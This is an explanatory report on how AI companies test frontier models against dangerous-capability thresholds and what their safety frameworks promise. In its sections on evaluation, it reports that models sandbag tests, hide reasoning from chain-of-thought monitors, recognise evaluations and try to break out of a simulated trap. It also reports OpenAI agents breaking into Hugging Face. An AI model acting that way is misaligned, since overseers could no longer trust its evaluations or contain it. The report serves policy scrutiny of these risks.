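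The standard also has drawbacks. It can be very hard to satisfy, because no finite set of tests can exclude every way of getting more out of a model. The public also learns little about how likely the danger is, since a company may say it cannot rule out a capability whether it thinks the chance is 5 per cent or 80 per cent. And the argument for tolerating false alarms is easiest to accept when the company only has to apply a filter it has ready. If it had to withhold the model indefinitely, a false alarm would cost it far more, and it might start to ask for proof that the model has the capability.

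### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed the relevant threshold, which was an earlier version of the one for non-novel weapons.

Anthropic made part of the decision before it evaluated the model. The preceding model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to need only the ordinary protections, but it had improved on some proxy tasks. After releasing it, Anthropic decided to use the stronger protections for its next most advanced model, even if the company had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready and to learn from operating them.

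The test results then gave Anthropic further reason to apply stronger protections. Its *System card* (2025) covered a wide range of tests, including sessions with experts and trials of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people with planning. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tasks, and outside testers reported that it behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, improved more modestly, and Anthropic kept it under the ordinary protections.

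This evidence supports the precaution better than any claim about what a novice could do. Most of it comes from comparing Claude models with one another, and the outside testers' impression, though useful, is hard to convert into a level of risk. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further work showed that the model was below the threshold. It also had to rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and said it had.

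### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, but acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), an OpenAI researcher said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the product without comprehensive protections, though he could not say for sure that it met the definition of High.

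*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, found that the model's results on biological tests were similar to those of earlier models such as o3. OpenAI reasoned that those models were already on the cusp of the threshold. A series of small gains could carry a model across without any one release standing out. The argument is a good one, because a company that only checked whether the latest gain was large might never declare that a model had crossed.

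The experts' findings were mixed. SecureBio gave the agent ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio also thought the agent's ability to combine many sources would be particularly useful to a malicious person. Seven other specialists each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They expected it to help people with laboratory experience most. But it still gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months, and inexperienced users would need practical skills it could not provide. The specialists worried most about a persistent novice with resources.

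OpenAI used almost the same wording in *GPT-5*, the system card for its next main model, when it classified the model's reasoning version as High. The company had first taken this precaution for one product, but now usually took it for its leading models.

### What a trial with novices found

The most direct way to settle the question is to give novices laboratory work and see whether a model helps. Hong and colleagues reported such a trial in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the whole set of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

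These percentages represent four of 77 people in one group and five of 76 in the other. With so few successes, the trial could not measure a small effect. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six or seven points better. The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to complete the work, but weak evidence against a smaller gain. Even five more successes per hundred attempted attacks could matter a great deal.

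The trial casts some doubt on how much written tests reveal, because models that scored above many experts on practical questions did not visibly help participants complete laboratory work. It also suggests that the precautions of 2025 may have come earlier than necessary, though nobody could have known that when the companies released the models. However, the finding concerns the average participant, so it is weak evidence about the persistent, well-resourced novice who worried OpenAI's specialists.

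The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. By the time its results appeared, companies had released more capable models, and people may have become better at using them. A company could reasonably cite the trial as a baseline for new research, but could not use it to clear a model released in late 2026. Trials like this take months, and developers release new models faster than researchers can test them this way.

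### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

Cyber capability is easier to test, because testers can let a model attack a copy of real software on their own computers. OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that, as a precaution, it was already planning as though every new model could reach the High level.

In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests and expert assessments raised the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level. On the night of 6 August, while the evaluations were still preliminary, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out, and it announced that conclusion the next day. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra met the threshold.

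Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the material before, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and combined them into working attacks on each.

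A model that finds a new flaw in real software and exploits it has done part of the dangerous task itself, and it can't have done so by repeating memorised answers. This is stronger evidence than either company had for its biological decisions in 2025. OpenAI was able to move from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in 25 days, whereas it had still not settled the biological question about ChatGPT agent when it launched the product.

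The decision still required some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the expert-led examples in *Path to Astra* involve one browser and one operating system. It's reasonable to expect that a model able to break into both could break into others, but that is an inference. OpenAI released Astra two days later with additional safeguards.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the line between known and novel weapons

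Anthropic now calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace scarce specialists. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic used separate automated tests for the two levels in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. The tests for the higher level included difficult research problems in biological design. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a more capable model, on 1 September and gave it the same classification as Opus 5.5. Outsiders have examined that decision in some detail.

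*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, reported that the decision depended mostly on sessions with experts. The experts thought the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a reliable sense of when its technical advice was right. The reviewers agreed that the model probably had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but they were less satisfied with the evidence because fewer than ten experts may have taken part and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

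The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation on one automated test. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had a two-hour limit on using its tools and a fixed allowance of text worth about $50. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing power, so the reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the limit or show how the score changed with it.

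Anthropic's models seem to have come closer to the CB-2 threshold during 2026. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, Anthropic called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that alone is not enough to cross the threshold as Anthropic reworded it in May.

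### Tests that no longer separate models

A test becomes saturated when models score so well that it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. By July 2025, OpenAI's virology test was nearly saturated as a way of ruling out danger, since even GPT-4o beat the human average. Astra reached the maximum score on ExploitBench.

When a model scores high on an easy test, the result does not show that the model is dangerous, but the company can no longer use the test to show that it is safe. The company can build a harder test, as OpenAI did for Astra, but this takes time, and models may soon score high on the new test too. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 knew of no automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had introduced since 28 May.

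Companies then rely more on judgement. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model saturated many of Anthropic's concrete tests, and the 2026 policy put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Unlike a test score, an overall assessment can account for safeguards and how people use a model. But outsiders will find it harder to say that the company reached the wrong answer.

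### Models that recognise tests

A capability test relies on the model doing its best. A model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, could appear to be below a threshold it had crossed. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

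A model can recognise a test without sandbagging. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic acknowledged that the model could often tell an evaluation from real use even when it did not say so. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but expected later models to recognise tests better and mention it less often.

OpenAI has tested sandbagging more directly. Astra managed to underperform without getting caught when OpenAI pushed it to, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI emphasised that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can sandbag undetected but are not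 evidence that it does so on its own initiative.

A model's ability to hide what it can do weakens a claim that it is safe far more than a claim that it is dangerous. Astra could not have faked an attack that worked on real software, but a poor result from a model that can hide its ability proves little. Tests of behaviour are even more vulnerable to this problem. In OpenAI's simulated trap, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. Astra's result could mean that it is well behaved or that it recognised the trap.

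### Developers that assess their own models

The company that built the model usually chooses the threat model, the tests and the baseline, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It may miss something even if it is honest, and it has commercial reasons to prefer a result below the threshold. Release schedules add pressure. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the Opus 4.6 system card, highlighted Anthropic's disclosure that it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. Anthropic discussed this in the card under the heading of evaluation integrity "under time pressure". An untrustworthy model would have had access to the tools meant to detect it.

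Outside testers help, but their influence depends on what the company gives them. SecureBio studied ChatGPT agent before its release and published its findings in OpenAI's system card. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for dangers such as the model acting autonomously, but disclosed no equivalent check for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers considered this highly concerning because the decision relied so heavily on the opinions of a few experts whose full findings were not public.

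They proposed that an outside assessor see all the non-public evidence, put follow-up questions to the company and publish a conclusion. SecureBio had already done something similar for one of Anthropic's periodic risk reports. The company would not have to make dangerous details public, and the review could be quicker than repeating every test. However, the company would still choose what evidence to gather and make the final decision.

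## What have companies promised to do when a threshold is crossed?

Most large developers have promised that if they decide a model has crossed a threshold, or cannot rule it out, they will add safeguards before releasing it. Fewer have committed in writing to withhold the model if the safeguards are not good enough, and those that have usually reserve this for extreme cases.

### The Seoul commitments

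The strongest joint promise by companies appears in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed to it on 21 May 2024, the summit's opening day, and four more joined later. The first sixteen included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

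Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. It would continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. The signatories also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot reduce the risk enough. This clause covers development as well as deployment, so a company could not comply by keeping a dangerous model for its own research.

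The clause leaves most of the decisions to the company. A signatory chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government and other "trusted actors" as appropriate, and judges whether a model has reached them. A company could set its thresholds so high that the clause would never apply. According to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but no outsider has to make that assessment.

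The clause also applies only to frontier models, which the text defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If a company behind the leaders released a model with a dangerous ability that the leaders' models had a year earlier, the clause would not cover it. The agreement is voluntary, and signatories may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the changes publicly.

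Supporters valued different parts of the agreement. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, welcomed it as a way of setting "red lines". Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, and added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Anna Makanju, a vice president of OpenAI, particularly welcomed the commitments' emphasis on refining companies' approaches as the science develops. The agreement supports all three views because it contains both a firm promise to halt dangerous models and thresholds and methods that companies can revise.

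The signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Meta published *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) that February, citing the Seoul commitment as its reason. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, ten from the original sixteen signatories and two from NVIDIA and Magic. The original signatories missing from METR's list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

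METR's list had twelve companies in November 2026, but METR had last revised it in December 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that was not among the original signatories, published a policy in December 2026, so the total is at least thirteen. It may well be higher, because California now requires large developers to publish frameworks.

A company can publish a framework without including the Seoul clause. METR recorded whether each policy had conditions for halting deployment and, separately, for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for development, and Cohere had neither. On METR's reading, only six of the twenty signatories had put both halves of the clause into their own policies by the end of 2025. Anthropic has since made its promise to pause depend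 partly on its rivals.

### Six ways to respond

Suppose tests show that a new model crosses a threshold by greatly helping novices produce a known pathogen. From the weakest response to the strongest, the company can report the result, review whether to continue, add safeguards, restrict access, withhold the model from deployment, or halt its development.

A company that has promised only to report that a model crossed a threshold can still release the model, and not all companies promise even this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses the leading developers, recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

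A promise of review requires particular people to examine the evidence before work continues. This makes someone responsible for the decision, but that person can still approve the release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on its models, but the company's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute wanted OpenAI to remove that power.

A promise to add safeguards helps more when the safeguards have to meet a high standard. A filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop someone who has spent months looking for a way around it.

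A company that restricts access might let only a few hundred vetted biologists use the model. Fewer people can then look for weaknesses in the safeguards, and the company knows who they are. But one dishonest customer may still be enough to cause a disaster.

If the company withholds deployment, customers cannot use the model, but its staff might if the promise covers only external release. The Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before a model is used broadly inside the company.

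Halting development stops the company from making the model more capable. It can also reduce dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the weights or an AI agent breaking out of its test environment. This measure hurts the company most, because rivals can use the time to catch up or pull ahead.

Stronger responses usually include the weaker ones, but a company could stop training its next model while still selling the current one. Halting development therefore does not always protect the public more than withholding deployment, particularly if the current model is the dangerous one.

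If a company promises not to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it has implicitly promised to withhold the model when adequate safeguards do not exist. But a company that writes down only the promise of safeguards does not have to say who would declare that they had failed, how long it would wait, or whether its staff could use the model in the meantime. When a launch is near, it also has a strong reason to decide that its safeguards are adequate. An explicit promise to withhold the model doesn't remove that temptation, but it makes a breach easier to recognise.

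### What the main frameworks promise

The table compares what the main companies usually do when a model crosses a threshold with the strongest response in their policies.

| Framework | Usual response | Strongest response | When the strongest response applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Add safeguards | Halt development | Risk is still Critical after safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Add safeguards | Halt development | Model is at the Critical level and OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards |
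| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Review and add safeguards | Halt deployment or development | Available safeguards may not be sufficient, though a halt is only one option |
| Meta, 2025 | Add safeguards | Halt development | Meta cannot mitigate a Critical risk |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Add safeguards | Halt deployment and development | Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk |
| Amazon, 2025 | Add safeguards | Withhold deployment | Model has crossed a threshold and lacks appropriate safeguards |
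| xAI, 2025 | Add safeguards | Withhold deployment | Model does not meet xAI's numerical criteria for deployment |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Report and add safeguards | Halt development | Conditions that include Anthropic's position relative to its rivals |

Every company in the table ordinarily responds with safeguards. Each also has some provision for withholding a model or halting its development, but only if safeguards are missing or inadequate, and the company decides whether they are. None promises to withhold a model with a particular capability regardless of its safeguards.

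OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, came closest to a fixed limit. OpenAI graded each model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after mitigation. It would deploy a model only if the grade after mitigation was Medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that grade was High or lower.

The 2025 version applies the grades to the model's capability and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. At the High level, OpenAI must have these safeguards before it deploys the model. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

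The two versions would differ in how they treat a model with High biological capability and filters that block most, but not all, dangerous requests. Under the 2023 version, assessors would grade the risk again with the filters on, and OpenAI could not release the model if the grade was still High. Under the 2025 version, the capability would remain High whatever the filters did, and OpenAI could release the model if it concluded that the filters sufficiently minimised the risk.

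Both decisions require judgement, so a lenient assessor could have approved the model under either version. But under the 2023 version, anyone who saw a High residual grade on a released model would have known that OpenAI had broken its policy. A breach of the 2025 version is harder to catch, because an outsider would have to show that the risk was not "sufficiently" small.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds and most of the text dated from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra as Critical.

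OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards but does not appear to be the promised rewrite. During research, OpenAI uses sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. For internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the statement, OpenAI will also require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI expected these requirements to slow its releases. It had also built a "Control Room" that can, within 35 seconds of an instruction, stop research systems from producing further model output. A company that runs many AI agents needs something like this to keep a promise to halt development, but having it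 doesn't commit the company to using it.

Google's policy makes a halt optional. In the February 2025 version, Google wrote that it might pause deployment or further development if readily available mitigations might not be enough. It also required a corporate governance body to accept the case for a model's safeguards before general release. After the policy changed later that year, METR still counted Google among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

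Meta's wording was firmer. If a model reached its Critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, the company wrote, "we will stop development". At the High level, Meta would not release the model and would limit access to a research team until it had reduced the risk. However, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model would probably not meet them, however dangerous it was.

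Microsoft promised to pause both development and deployment if it identified a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate. Like the similar Seoul clause, this promise lets the company decide what counts as sufficient. Amazon promised to apply "appropriate safeguards" to a model that crossed a critical threshold, and not to deploy the model without them. METR found no condition in Amazon's policy for halting development, so Amazon could keep making such a model more capable while it worked on the safeguards.

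xAI relied more on numbers. Under its policy of August 2025, a model was acceptable for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests used in testing. Outsiders can check this figure, but it is a weak limit for a dangerous model. If a model answered 5 per cent of attempts and each attempt were independent, a person who tried 20 times would have a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, of getting at least one answer. xAI also described its thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize", which weakens the promise further.

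Anthropic once had one of the firmest policies, but since February 2026 its commitment to pause has depended partly on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors. It made two new promises on 30 November 2026. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

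The 14-day wait applies whatever tests find, so Anthropic can't avoid it by interpreting a result favourably. In that respect it is firmer than most of the promises in the table. But the wait is short, Anthropic calls it experimental, and the company decides which models advance the frontier. The wait also restricts one kind of internal use and does not by itself prevent Anthropic from selling the model.

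Amodei made a broader promise in the same essay, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quoted. He thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and that AI could be built safely. But he wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This would be the strongest response on the scale, since it covers the whole company. But it has no threshold or test, and would take effect only if Anthropic's leaders changed their minds.

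On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Under their proposal, a system could cross each successive threshold only once the right safeguards were ready. This was a proposal for society, not a commitment by OpenAI.

### Models that anyone can download

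Most of these promises assume that the developer keeps control of the model and can improve a filter after someone finds a way around it, ban a user, or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights can do none of these things and cannot undo a mistaken release, because other people can run the model on their own computers and share copies.

Publishing a model's weights rules out several of the intermediate responses, because monitoring and access limits work only on the developer's own service. The developer can still remove dangerous capabilities before release, for instance by filtering the training data, or give the model to trusted users first. Otherwise, it must either publish the weights or withhold them.

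*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, examined practices in several countries and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. It proposed several levels of openness, with the permitted level depending on a model's demonstrated safety.

Developers have serious reasons to publish weights. Meta argued that free access to powerful and often expensive technology levels the playing field and encourages competition. Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more.

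Henry Papadatos, of the research group SaferAI, thought Delangue's claim was overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos concluded that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. The Hugging Face case partly supports Delangue, but Hugging Face is a technology company with skilled engineers, and few hospitals could respond as it did.

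In an earlier account of how its models work, DeepSeek said it was committed to open-sourcing them and released all of its model weights under a permissive licence. On 3 December 2026, it published a policy under which it may keep some weights private. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, described the 12-page policy in detail for Chinese readers.

The policy covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models:

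| Tier | How the model compares in that risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model in DeepSeek's reference set | DeepSeek may publish them |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against the red lines, safeguards, testing without protective filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
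| L3 | At or above the frontier | DeepSeek may not publish them unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek assigns a tier separately in each area, so a model with modest overall scores can still face the strictest rule if it is unusually good at hacking. For L2 models, DeepSeek also considers a staged release and prefers safeguards that still work after people download the model. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) noted that the tests must leave out the protections DeepSeek adds to its own service. This makes the tests more realistic, because someone who downloads the model does not get those protections.

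Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explained that, under DeepSeek's policy, approval to offer a model through the website or to other programs does not automatically allow the company to publish the weights for download. If DeepSeek cannot show the required safety margin, it can delay the release, substitute a different version or restrict some capabilities, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. If it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with that release.

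DeepSeek's rule for L3 weights is one of the clearest promises by any developer to withhold something, because it forbids publication unless the company can justify it. But the boundaries between tiers move as other companies release better models. Suppose that on DeepSeek's cyber tests the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the frontier is at 80. A new DeepSeek model scores 65, which puts it in L2, so it has to pass the red-line analysis. A month later another company releases an open-weight model that scores 70. DeepSeek's unchanged model is now in L1, and DeepSeek can publish it without that analysis.

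Because the baseline moves with the market, each release can make the next one easier to justify, even if the first was a mistake. DeepSeek partly addresses this by recording a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk. But it does not appear to require a red-line analysis for L1 models, so the cumulative total may have little effect on their release.

Outsiders will also find it hard to check the red lines. According to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek based them mainly on expert judgement and emerging international discussion. The company documents the safety margin internally, and 程 pointed out that it is still an open question how to quantify it. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams.

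DeepSeek does promise to publish a model card with every general-purpose model, summarising the test results and the reasons for the release. It also commissioned an outside assessment of one of its models from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, which published the results in November 2026. Chinese developers have usually disclosed less. The Bulgarian report cited an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent.

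### How specific the promises are

METR checked which provisions each framework contained. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much those provisions committed a company to. They scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework, explained the score and suggested improvements.

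The criteria covered how companies identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the whole process. To do well, a company had to state how much risk it would accept, choose measurable signs of danger, and say in advance how effective its safeguards would have to be. It also had to commit to pausing development or deployment if the safeguards fell short.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

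Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. They also found it unclear who could make or veto the final decision. This is consistent with METR's finding that most frameworks contain conditions for halting, because many companies describe circumstances in which they might stop, but far fewer commit to stopping.

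Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores are unsurprising for a young industry judged by the standards of much older ones. The benchmark was also partly their own, since it followed earlier work led by co-author Siméon Campos. Someone who thought it premature to put figures on AI risk would give less weight to the criteria for measurable limits. The scores also depend on the assessors' judgement and measure written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly.

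Stelling and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids some of these objections. They combined the best score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was largest for governance, where the combined practices would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20 per cent. Companies can't easily argue that these measures are impossible, because at least one competitor has already committed to each of them.

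The results cover the frameworks of 2025. Anthropic's 34 per cent does not apply to the policy it adopted in February 2026, and the study predates DeepSeek's framework.

Vague wording also matters more now that some frameworks have legal force. Under California's Senate Bill 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation is still unclear. If a company has promised not to deploy a model above a stated level of risk, a regulator can at least compare the promise with the release, whereas a company that promised only to consider a pause can release the model and show that it considered one.

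## How did companies qualify or withdraw those promises?

Companies qualified their promises mainly with escape clauses, which let a developer relax its rules if a rival is less careful. Anthropic had a narrow escape clause in 2023 and broadened it in 2024. In February 2026 it replaced its general promise to pause with narrower promises that depend on its competitors.

### How an escape clause works

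Suppose two companies have equally capable models that could help someone attack a power grid. The first company's policy requires filters that stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests. The second company then releases its model with filters that stop only 50 per cent. Attackers will probably choose the second model, so the first company's filters now protect the public much less, but they still cost money and block some legitimate users. An escape clause would let the first company weaken its filters.

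When a clause lets a company lower its standards in response to a rival, the wording determines how much of the original promise remains. The clause can require strong proof of what the rival has done or very little, and it can limit how far the company may lower its standards.

| Policy | What another developer must do | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Scale AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and explain the case publicly as far as possible |
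| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not adopt similar protocols | Reconsider adopting its own | None specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires for that danger | Confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |

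Anthropic's 2023 clause let it relax its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state's AI programme had to be stopped and Anthropic's own AI would help with the defence. The 2024 clause, in a footnote, let it relax them in response to any sufficiently careless developer, including an ordinary commercial competitor, and no longer required it to consult a government first. Anthropic's reason also changed. It now argued that its own model would add little to a danger that already existed.

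A wide range of events can trigger OpenAI's clause, but its conditions are the strictest. In the example, OpenAI could not lower its filters to 50 per cent because they would have to stay stronger than its rival's. It could perhaps lower them to 60 per cent if it judged that this would not meaningfully add to the danger. If another company later released a similar model with filters that stopped 30 per cent of requests, OpenAI could reconsider again. The least careful company can therefore lead the others to weaken their filters, though each would have to announce the change.

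Meta had less need for a separate clause. Its policy used the wording "uniquely enable", so a rival's release could already take a Meta model out of the policy's scope without Meta announcing anything.

### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own list of required protections. The company promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to put those protections in place.

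The first policy also required Anthropic to carry out a full assessment whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to leave a sixfold buffer below the danger level, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering the alarm would be tested again, after at most a fourfold increase, before it could reach that level.

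Version 2.0, of October 2024, removed much of this detail. According to Anthropic's changelog, it kept the "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". But it dropped the fixed buffer, the rule that testers use 1 per cent of the training compute to draw out a model's abilities, and the tests chosen in advance. It also raised the maximum interval between assessments from three months to six.

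Anthropic made these changes because the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones, and because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. Instead of fixed tests, it required staff to make a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. This could be stricter, because a model that passed every old test might still fail to satisfy a sceptical reviewer. It also made a breach harder for outsiders to detect, because what counts as sufficiently far is a matter of opinion.

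In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company developed models at the level below. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It explained, correctly, that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, but the change removed its deadline for defining the tests. The same revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

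Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 and first applied its ASL-3 protections. The new version narrowed the range of insiders whom the ASL-3 standard had to stop from stealing model weights. The earlier standard had excluded only the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, while version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

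Anthropic argued that ASL-3 mainly concerned many people getting unrestricted help with known weapons. It said that a jailbreak that worked on every dangerous request was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal the model. This account of the threat is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, and no outsider could tell whether the company would have met the earlier version.

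None of these revisions withdrew the basic promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to the changelog, neither 2025 revision changed the 2024 footnote, so the promise was already weaker than the policy's opening sentence.

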